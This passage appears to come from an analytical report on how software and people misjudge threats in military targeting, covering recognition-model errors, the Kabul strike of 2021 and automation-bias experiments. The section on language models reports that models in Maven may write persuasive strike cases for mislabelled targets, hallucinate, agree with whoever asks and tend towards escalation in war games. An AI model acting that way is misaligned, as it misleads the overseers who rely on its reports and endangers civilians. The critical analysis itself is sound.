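This is evidence of what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often. The 25 per cent is a general's rough recollection, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy. He also didn't say whether the program detected missiles that weren't there or missed real ones. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", though the original report described only a test with a second sensor. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

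### How false flags arise

A recognition model learns from labelled examples, and people collect military images largely because they show something military. If half the vehicles in a training set are missile launchers, the model will call an ambiguous vehicle a launcher on evidence that is much too weak for a road where launchers are rare. Developers can correct for this by raising the decision threshold if they can reasonably estimate how rare launchers are.

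A shortage of harmless lookalikes in the training set is harder to correct. A model trained on thousands of launchers and very few water tankers may have learned to detect a long vehicle with a cylinder on top. This distinguishes launchers from cars but not from tankers, and no threshold will separate two things that the model scores alike. Pierson writes that negative examples, images without the target, often matter as much as positive ones. Both faults mainly produce false threats.

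A change of terrain or sensor can make a recognition model miss real targets or raise false alarms. Snow may hide the outline by which the model recognises a tank, or give farm machinery an outline closer to a tank's than to anything else in the training images. Defense One cites the researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings, who calls an algorithm "brittle" when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Makers of driverless cars can respond by filming more streets, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. These can add angles and weather that the developers have thought of, but they are less likely to help with conditions nobody anticipated.

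Pierson reports that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as an enemy adapts, and that procurement approvals freeze a model at the version officials approved. A model can therefore pass its test, become less accurate as the enemy adapts, and go uncorrected.

How much recognition error a force will tolerate depends on where it expects to fight. Manson reports that target recognition aboard American drones has not been successful so far. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers. The algorithms sometimes did, but late deliveries, bureaucratic disputes and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone also hampered the effort. Planners told her that in a war at sea they might accept algorithms that could detect a ship without identifying it. They would declare an area of sea hostile and assume that civilian ships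 had left it. This argument is sound if the assumption is true, because nearly everything the software flagged would then be an enemy. But the software could not distinguish a fishing boat that had stayed behind from an enemy ship, and the force's own ships would be at risk too.

Camouflage mostly causes recognition systems to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets his drones face because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage can also lead to false alarms if developers lower the detection threshold to catch half-hidden vehicles.

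Decoys are designed to create false threats. An inflatable tank is shaped like a tank, so a model that labels it "tank" is doing what its developers trained it to do. In an American exercise in 2020, software found a tank in satellite images and a rocket launcher fired on it. Accounts differ on whether that tank was decommissioned or inflatable. The label counts as a success in an exercise either way, but in war a strike on an inflatable tank wastes a missile and endangers anyone nearby.

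Another source of false flags is a fixed list of labels with no "unknown". Many classifiers give each label a raw score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual method, called softmax, works like this, where e is about 2.718:

confidence in a label = e^(score for that label) / (sum of e^(score) over all the labels)

Suppose the labels are launcher, tank and truck. A real launcher scores 10 for launcher and 7 for each of the other labels, which gives a confidence of 91 per cent that it is a launcher. A combine harvester, which was not in the model's training data, doesn't closely resemble any of the three and scores 3 for launcher and 0 for the others. The model's confidence that the harvester is a launcher is also 91 per cent, because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. The result omits the low scores, which might have warned a reviewer that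 the object was unfamiliar.

Many detectors avoid part of this problem because they can leave an object unmarked. Developers can also add an "unknown" label, like the one Patriot and Aegis operators have for radar tracks, for objects that score low on every other label. It would apply to the harvester, but also to some badly lit launchers. Without such a label, the mix of labels on the list affects which errors occur. If most are weapons, the system will tend to label unfamiliar harmless objects as threats, and if many are civilian, it is more likely to label an unfamiliar launcher as a truck.

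### What a confidence score is worth

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the labels it scores at 90 per cent are right. The Air Force program was badly miscalibrated on the second sensor's data.

A model can also lose its calibration without getting worse at telling launchers from tankers. If developers calibrated it on images in which half the vehicles were launchers, a score of 90 per cent would mean only a 15.5 per cent probability that a vehicle on the road in the worked example was a launcher. Someone who knows roughly how rare launchers are can correct the score with Bayes' rule. The correction would not fix the Air Force program, because it assumes that the evidence behind a score is as strong as it was in testing. Hiding every flag below a set score might not help either, since wrong labels with high scores would still appear.

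Pierson says there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores. In her experience, this makes analysts too cautious, and they check everything by hand even where models outperform people working alone. She wants software to make the first search by default and people to scan images by hand only when they can justify it. That would free analysts to study the flagged objects more closely, which should help them identify false threats. It would also remove the people most likely to notice what the software missed, so the case for it depends on the model's miss rate where it is used.

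### Language models and intent

The language models now in Maven add a different kind of error. Manson says they speed up decisions but do not find targets in images. Military Times reported that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. A model that works from text depends on the labels it receives. If vision software has mislabeled a water tanker as a launcher, the language model may write a persuasive case for striking it, and a reviewer who reads the case may not open the image. Language models can also make things up, an error known as hallucination. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports this error in Air Force trials. A test that counts misidentified tanks would not detect either problem.

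A system's accuracy in identifying objects is also little evidence that it can judge intent accurately. Both armies in Ukraine use T-72s, so correctly identifying one does not show which side it belongs to. The reported error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender counts only mistakes about whether people belonged to an armed group.

Manson mentions two tendencies that could distort a language model's reading of intent. Models tend to agree with the person asking, so an analyst who asks whether a convoy is preparing an attack may get a yes mainly because of how the question was phrased. She also says that several studies have found a tendency towards escalation. However, war games in which models escalate are weak evidence that they misread intentions, because a model might judge its opponent correctly and still recommend a harsh response. To test a model's judgement of intent, researchers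 would have to fix the opponent's plan in advance and compare the model's guess with it.

In real operations, testers can rarely check whether a prediction that someone would attack was correct. They can establish whether an object was a launcher by finding a better photograph or inspecting the wreck. But if a force strikes a driver because software or an officer judged that he was about to attack, nobody can observe what he would have done. The outcome is known mostly when the force held its fire, and those cases probably looked less threatening to begin with. A model trained on them, or a test built on them, would therefore be least reliable for the drivers who look most dangerous.

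## How people misjudge threats without a machine

People also misjudge threats without software, so any aid should be compared with their unaided record. The careful reviewer in the worked example wrongly approved 15 per cent of the harmless vehicles, but real reviewers' error rates vary with how much time they have, what they expect to see and how often real threats appear. Psychologists have measured several of these influences, and military reviews of civilian deaths describe similar mistakes in the field.

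### Deciding whether to shoot

In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published a video game that became the most common laboratory test of the decision to shoot. The player sees a series of neighbourhood scenes until a man appears in one, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone. The player then presses one button to shoot or another to hold fire. According to the summary of early results in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, White players correctly shot armed men more often when the men were Black, and players correctly held fire on unarmed men more often when the men were White. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for shooting Black men.

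How racial bias affects decisions to shoot depends on how much time people have. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, players with 630 milliseconds to answer tend to shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in delays instead of errors, and players take longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White man.

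Later work has mostly confirmed that a target's apparent race or ethnicity affects the decision to shoot, but there is weaker evidence that it reliably leads people to shoot more unarmed targets. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin's 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies found small effects on reaction speed and the threshold for shooting, between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a study with a large sample, found that participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men but treated unarmed men of both races alike. It suggests that questions about prejudice, asked beforehand, may have made people more careful. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, about 440 police officers and civilians made fewer errors and answered faster when an armed man looked Arab than when he looked White.

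Software that detected guns by shape alone could correct this bias and give people longer to decide. Both are inferences, because none of these studies tested an aid. Software could also reinforce the bias. If developers trained it on labels from people who required less evidence against one group, it would also flag that group on less evidence, and its flags would seem to confirm the reviewer's first impression.

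Where people look also matters. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to efficient use of attention. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 per cent. This is encouraging for training, which can reduce wrongful shooting. It also suggests that an enlarged view of the hands may help more than a box drawn around the whole person, though none of these studies tested this.

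### Anger and a gun in the hand

A mood unrelated to the target can still affect a person's judgement of it. In 2010 Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno reported that making people angry led them to mistake harmless objects for guns more often, but not guns for harmless objects. They attributed this to angry people expecting to meet more guns. It is unclear how well the result would hold up in a large replication.

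Small studies of bodily and emotional states warrant particular caution. *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes*, for example, reports that racial bias in the shooting game changed with the phase of the player's heartbeat. The experiment had 30 participants, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about 3 times in 100.

In 2012 Jessica Witt and James Brockmole reported that people holding a gun were more likely to say that someone else held one than were people holding a neutral object, such as a ball. Merely having a gun in the room did not have this effect. Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld retested this surprising result in *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* (2020). They acknowledge that the second of the original experiments had only 38 participants, which gave it at most a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect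 of the size it reported.

The new experiment had 212 student participants. Each student stood about five feet from a large screen showing a masked man who held either a gun or a shoe. The student held a toy gun in one half of the experiment and a kitchen spatula in the other, raising it to report a gun and lowering it to report a shoe. The effect appeared again in reaction times and in the share of correct answers, but not in the signal detection measure of bias, where the original study had found it.

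This is a partial replication, and its method doesn't rule out that people find it easier to raise a toy gun at an armed man than to raise a spatula at him, which would change their speed without changing what they saw. Witt and colleagues also found little sign that experience with guns, personality or impulsiveness made a difference, so if the effect is real, choosing calmer operators may not remove it.

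A machine's score does not change with the operator's anger, so seeing it could steady the operator's judgement. But if anger works by making people expect a threat, a "hostile" label may do much the same. It is also unknown whether anything like the gun effect occurs in a program such as Maven, where the user can inspect a target and order the strike on the same screen.

### When threats become rare

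Most vehicles on most roads are harmless, and two well-known findings seem to disagree about how this affects the person watching them. In one, from 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people faces one at a time and asked whether each was threatening. When the researchers made threatening faces rarer, people began to call neutral faces threatening. By this finding, observers would see more false threats as a war winds down.

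Experiments on visual search usually find the reverse. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target among other objects. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the scenes contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of scenes did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In the two experiments of *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare threatening targets as they missed other rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

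*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

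Some of this shift is sensible, because the best threshold rises as targets become rarer. If misses and false alarms matter equally, an observer should require 99 times as much evidence when the base rate falls from 50 to 1 per cent. Missing more targets when they are rare is a mistake only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is for a radiologist looking for cancer.

Feedback explains much of the difference between the two findings. When people learn after every answer whether they were right, they keep hearing that "no target" was correct, and they become more reluctant to report a target. In the pooled studies, feedback increased this shift by about one standard deviation. People without feedback have only their own answers to go by. Caruso and colleagues suggest that after a long run of "not threatening" answers, they may start to doubt their idea of what a threat looks like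 and widen it.

Using tasks like Levari's, Lyu and colleagues reproduced his result when they withheld feedback, but found the opposite effect when they gave it. In other settings, Wolfe found only a slight widening of the category when people classified skin lesions without feedback, and two other teams found no reliable widening when people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells.

Like people in search experiments, an analyst looking for a tank has a definite object to find and is more likely to miss it when tanks are rare. Judging whether a driver means harm is more like judging Levari's faces, because there is no clear line between threatening and harmless and the analyst rarely learns whether the judgement was right. Rarity may therefore cause both missed objects and false judgements of intent in the same operation. This is an inference from laboratory experiments, which did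 not test it on soldiers.

The feedback soldiers do get is lopsided. They hear about an attack they failed to detect if it kills their comrades, but they may never learn that a man they shot was a farmer. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers and received exaggerated feedback about their misses. They became too ready to report cancer, which reversed the usual effect. A unit that has just been attacked may react the same way.

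Threats seem less rare to a reviewer who sees only vehicles flagged by software, because real threats are more common among those vehicles than in traffic as a whole. The reviewer should miss fewer real threats but will also tend to accept more false ones. Other ways of making targets seem common have had both effects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback on those trials. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

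### Civilians mistaken for fighters

The best public record of decisions in the field comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the American military. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, distinguishes two main ways forces harm civilians. In collateral damage, forces attack a real enemy and also hit civilians nearby. In misidentification, they attack civilians they believe are the enemy. Lewis called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, though the military had put much more effort into reducing collateral damage.

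CNA (2018) puts the share at about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused there. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. A helicopter crew that thought it was preventing an attack attacked a convoy carrying women and children.

The counts behind such figures began as public relations. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* explains that American and allied forces started tracking incidents in late 2008 to answer outside allegations. Staff entered each incident in a spreadsheet with its date, location, unit, type of operation and number of people harmed. Analysts then studied the incidents using operational records and, where they could, reports from the press and civil society. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010),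 the joint study on which Lewis relied, counted local non-combatants killed or wounded and warned that some data were poor or nonexistent.

A share of casualties is different from a share of incidents, because one mistaken airstrike on a convoy can harm more civilians than many shootings at checkpoints. The figure of one half may also be too low. If soldiers kill a farmer, believe he was a fighter and never visit the site, they record him as a dead enemy. Most importantly, the figure is the share of harmed civilians whom forces had mistaken for fighters, not the share of threat identifications that were wrong.

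Misjudged intent explains many of these cases. Lewis writes that misidentification often followed a decision to fire in self-defence at someone who seemed about to attack, such as a driver who ignored a warning to stop or people digging beside a military road. In Iraq, American troops killed or wounded more than 500 civilians in such encounters in the first half of 2005, mostly at checkpoints and around convoys. CNA found that the troops tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required.

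These errors fell when commanders changed the rules. Casualties at Iraqi checkpoints dropped significantly after new procedures in mid-2005. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year of new directives on airstrikes and checkpoints, along with other measures. Lewis found no apparent harm to the missions and no apparent increase in friendly casualties. Other things changed in those wars too, so the new rules may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a buyer who compares software with soldiers working under bad rules will overestimate what the software adds.

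Recognition software might have helped with the sickles, since a better view can help people tell a tool from a weapon. Lewis recommended sniper optics for that purpose. Accurate software could make things worse for the people digging beside the road. If it detected everyone who was digging, it would send many more people to a reviewer, who would still have to guess why they were digging. The casualty reviews contain no test of either idea.

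CNA has since examined over 2,000 incidents. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts them by 12 pathways to harm, and a single incident can involve several. One of the most closely documented cases involved both a mistaken target and civilians nobody had noticed.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the group.

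Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, described what happened next in a briefing, CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla pulled up at a compound that the Americans had linked to the group and were watching with as many as six drones.

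Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the strike cell in Qatar. The cell followed the car for eight hours. Men got in with bags, and unloaded bags and jugs at a second compound, which turned out to be the aid group's office. Around that time, a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, several men loaded the boot with items the watchers took for explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it. The watchers took him for an accomplice, and at 4:53 a missile hit the car.

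The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), finds no violation of the law and attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The watchers correctly saw a car, men, bags and jugs but misjudged what these meant.

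Eight hours of watching can strengthen a mistake. Suppose the car had a 5 per cent chance of belonging to an attacker when it first appeared, or odds of 1 to 19. The watchers then see five suspicious things and judge each twice as likely from an attacker as from an innocent driver. The odds rise by a factor of 32, and the chance becomes 63 per cent. But an aid worker also carries bags, loads jugs and makes several stops. If he was just as likely as an attacker to do each thing they saw, the chance should have stayed at 5 per cent.

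McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he spoke of extreme time pressure. Both descriptions fit, because the cell had eight hours to form a view of the car but only two minutes, between its arrival in the courtyard and the explosion, to check who else was there. The Washington Times (2021) reports that a child was visible on the video minutes before the strike, though Said thought analysts could easily have missed it. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes Said's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed.

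After the missile hit, the cell reported a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb. Investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Senior officers defended the strike for more than two weeks.

Sources disagree about how typical the strike was. Said advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" case, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions that advice, and RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) calls the causes "all too familiar". The threat that week was exceptional, but eight years earlier Lewis had described the same basic error of mistaking an innocent action for a sign of hostile intent. Expectation also shaped what the USS Vincennes crew believed they saw before they shot down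 an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Said recommended new procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. Software that marked every person in the courtyard might have helped with these checks by drawing attention to the child, if the video was clear enough. Software would probably have done less to reduce the bias and might have made it worse. A correct label of "white Toyota Corolla" would have matched the intelligence and given the watchers one more reason to believe it. To cast doubt on their theory, a system would have needed different information, such as a list of aid offices that included the second compound.

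## Laboratory experiments on automated aids and alarms

Experiments can measure how a machine's advice affects people, because researchers can give an aid to only half the participants and compare the two groups. Most of the classic experiments used automation much simpler than Maven, often a program that reported a fault when a gauge reading passed a limit. The idea of automation bias comes from this work, which also includes many cases of people ignoring a machine.

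### The simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

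The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although they could have found the mistakes by checking the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

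The published abstract states that participants without the aid did better. The NASA report's figures show this only for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, and students without it averaged 83.7. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events, but students lost about 2 when it missed events and about 4 when it gave bad instructions. Students with the aid therefore showed automation bias but still did better overall. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared at about ten failures of each kind per 100 events.

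The 3 per cent figure also makes students without the aid look more vigilant than they were. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing. Ordinary events required the correct button, and these students responded correctly to only 82 per cent of them.

The students with the aid estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who followed more of these instructions tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map.

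Skitka also tested whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and believe the machine anyway. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. On average they favoured neither source, and their choices followed the stated reliabilities. Skitka concluded that students had followed bad instructions in the simulator because they did not check them, which corresponds to what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. However, some students consistently preferred the computer and others the gauges, so a few may be prone to the strong form despite the average result. The written scenario also showed everyone the contrary reading and had no joystick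 task to distract them.

Experienced operators made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like a Boeing 747's. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely indicated a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

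Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator explaining a mistaken strike could do the same in good faith, so investigators have reason to check interviews against recordings. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

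### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. It is a loss of compliance, the tendency to act on an alert. In theory, false alarms should not affect reliance, the tendency to relax when there is no alert. If a machine never misses a fault, no alert means nothing is wrong, however many false alarms it has raised.

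Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which was published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students, in four groups of eight, used a joystick to follow a target while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60 per cent of trials, and the researchers told these groups in advance whether to expect false alarms or misses.

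| Aid | Ability to tell faults from safe readings (d′) | Average response time to a real fault, on trials with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (no alert, comparable trials) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid missed faults still responded immediately to its alerts, which were always right. Students whose aid raised false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also kept checking it when there was no alert, although this aid never missed a fault, and their joystick control suffered. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people regard the whole machine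 as unreliable.

An earlier paper, *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found compliance and reliance relatively independent in two drone simulations. Dixon and colleagues think those simulations had too few errors and too coarse a measure to detect the overlap. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which frequent false alarms drew people's gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks. With eight students in a group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

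The students distrusted the aid that raised false alarms, yet it probably increased their own false alarms. They accepted 35 per cent of its false alerts. Including the few errors they made when there was no alert, they reported a fault on about 30 per cent of the trials that had none. An unaided student with the sensitivity in the table and no bias towards either answer would do so on about 6 per cent. Similarly, a reviewer who is sceptical of targeting software may approve more harmless vehicles as targets than one without it.

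A general loss of trust also does not help people tell which alarms to ignore. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues reported that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. If one alarm in four is real and a person cannot tell which, responding to a random quarter of them means ignoring three-quarters of the real emergencies while still reacting to a quarter of the false ones.

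The effect of ignoring an alert depends on what the system does without operator input. If a strike needs approval, ignoring a false flag spares a farmer whose truck was mislabelled as a launcher, but ignoring a correct one spares a real launcher. In automatic engagement mode, Patriot fires unless somebody halts it, so an inattentive operator has the same effect as one who agrees.

### When nobody learns which alarms were false

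A more recent Canadian experiment on mine detection did not find that trust in an aid fell faster when it raised more false alarms. Fifty students looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. For each image, they recorded a first impression, saw advice from an automated aid and a supposed human colleague, and then gave a final answer. For every student, the aid was wrong on about 31 per cent of images. For half the students, it raised false alarms on 25 per cent of images and missed mines on about 6 per cent. For the rest, those figures were reversed.

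Trust in the aid, measured by questionnaire, fell during the session in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. But students whose aid raised fewer false alarms trusted the human colleague more, though this difference was only just statistically significant. They were also the only group to become more confident in themselves.

Feedback may explain why this result differs from Dixon and colleagues'. Their students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, but the mine hunters got feedback only during practice. A person who never learns that an alarm was false has little reason to distrust the next one. The researchers had also explained that the software looked for objects with mine-like features, so the mine hunters may have thought it was working correctly when it flagged a mine-shaped rock.

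This experiment reported what students said about the aid, not how often they followed it, so it does not show that false alarms leave compliance unchanged. Skitka's students had shown that the two can differ widely. The experiment still suggests that the cry-wolf effect is a poor safeguard against software that flags too much. An officer who seldom finds out whether a flagged vehicle was harmless is in a position more like that of the mine hunters.

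### Friend or foe

Another way to correct trust is to tell people how reliable the machine is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian experiments on an aid for infantry soldiers, including work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer identifies a friend, but no answer could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

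Participants in a simulation used an automated aid to decide whether to shoot. The researchers calculated the best decision threshold given the aid's reliability and compared it with the threshold participants used, much as Meyer and Kuchar do. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability when they weren't told it. Their trust in the aid depended on their estimates, and their use of it depended on their trust. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they trusted and used the aid appropriately.

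This is encouraging, and more specific than Skitka's warning to her students, which was only that their aid could make mistakes. But a reliability figure is correct only for conditions like those in which it was measured. Suppose a patrol meets 100 soldiers from its own side and 20 enemies, and one friendly transponder in 20 is broken. Five friendly soldiers and all 20 enemies give no answer, so 80 per cent of the people who don't answer are enemies. In a crowded market with another 880 civilians, none of whom has a transponder, 905 people give no answer and only about 2 per cent of them are enemies. Soldiers who had learned the 80 per cent figure in training would be dangerously overconfident there that a person who didn't answer was an enemy.

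### Better displays and procedures

A graded alert shows the person roughly how strong the machine's evidence is, instead of giving a plain yes or no. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such "likelihood alarm displays" in 1988.

The software in the worked example flagged 116 of 1,000 vehicles, and 15.5 per cent of its flags were right. Suppose it now labels a flag "likely" if the vehicle's score also passes a higher threshold that only 1 per cent of harmless vehicles reach, and labels the rest "possible". On the standard bell-curve version of signal detection theory, about 22 flags are "likely", and 55 per cent of those are right. Of the other 94, only 6 or 7 per cent are right. A reviewer who sees the labels knows to look for much stronger evidence in the image before approving a "possible" flag. But the reviewer may stop checking the "likely" flags, even though nearly half of them are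 on harmless vehicles.

Experimental support for graded displays in combat identification is limited. In another of the Canadian experiments, people were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared together instead of separately. Bryant presents the experiment mainly as a comparison of ways to show reliability, so it is weaker evidence that a graded display is better than a plain one.

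Simple reminders have worked less well. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor telling students that they must verify every instruction made a detectable difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of bad instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on missed events. Other trials have tested letting people experience the machine's failures during training.

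Working in pairs did not help either. The calculation in which a second careful reviewer spared 13 of 15 harmless vehicles assumed independent judgements. But these partners watched the same display and received the same instructions from the aid, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, conditions that make a second person a much weaker check.

Asking for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's is a more direct way to protect independence. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this procedure and two similar ones, which showed AI advice only on request or after a delay. In the online experiment, 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Taken together, the three procedures led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. However, people gave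 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice does not remove the bias. The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach's experiment made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct ones after seeing the AI's. People can also become too attached to their first answer. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screened X-rays with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often disregarded both. When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them always agrees with the person deciding, who may therefore not feel outvoted. In a targeting cell, an officer who had already decided that a truck was hostile could use that agreement to dismiss the one source that said otherwise.

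### Modern AI and real operators

Some of the classic findings appear to hold for modern AI. The 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, with 19,774 participants in total, partly confirm the older view that automation bias comes from excessive trust and limited attention. Earlier reviews of conventional aids had found that people trust a machine too much when its output is hard to check, even if they have no other task. The newer studies indicate that users' knowledge of AI and professional expertise also influence the bias. They also suggest that explanations of a system's output often make the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Experiments with targeting displays have examined this question too.

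Romeo and Conti recommend designs that get people to check the machine's output themselves, because putting more effort into verification reduces complacency. Skitka's "Verify" prompt failed, which suggests that displaying a word on the screen is not enough. Romeo and Conti's review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on AI advice. It also focused on over-reliance, so it is weak evidence on whether the cry-wolf effect persists.

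These experiments may overstate or understate the problem in war, and it is hard to know which. Most participants were students working for course credit or a small payment, with little reason to check carefully. Higher stakes might make operators more careful, or more afraid of missing a threat. The students also saw their aids fail often. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and the imperfect aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues failed 32 times in 40. An operator whose software has made no obvious mistake for weeks may check it less than these students did.

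The experiments also made errors easier to recognise than they usually are in war. Skitka's students knew their gauges were perfectly accurate, and the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew which kind of mistake to expect. An officer looking at a blurred truck has neither advantage. Real faults were also far more common in Dixon and colleagues' experiment than threats are on most roads, and an alert is more likely to be right when real problems are common.

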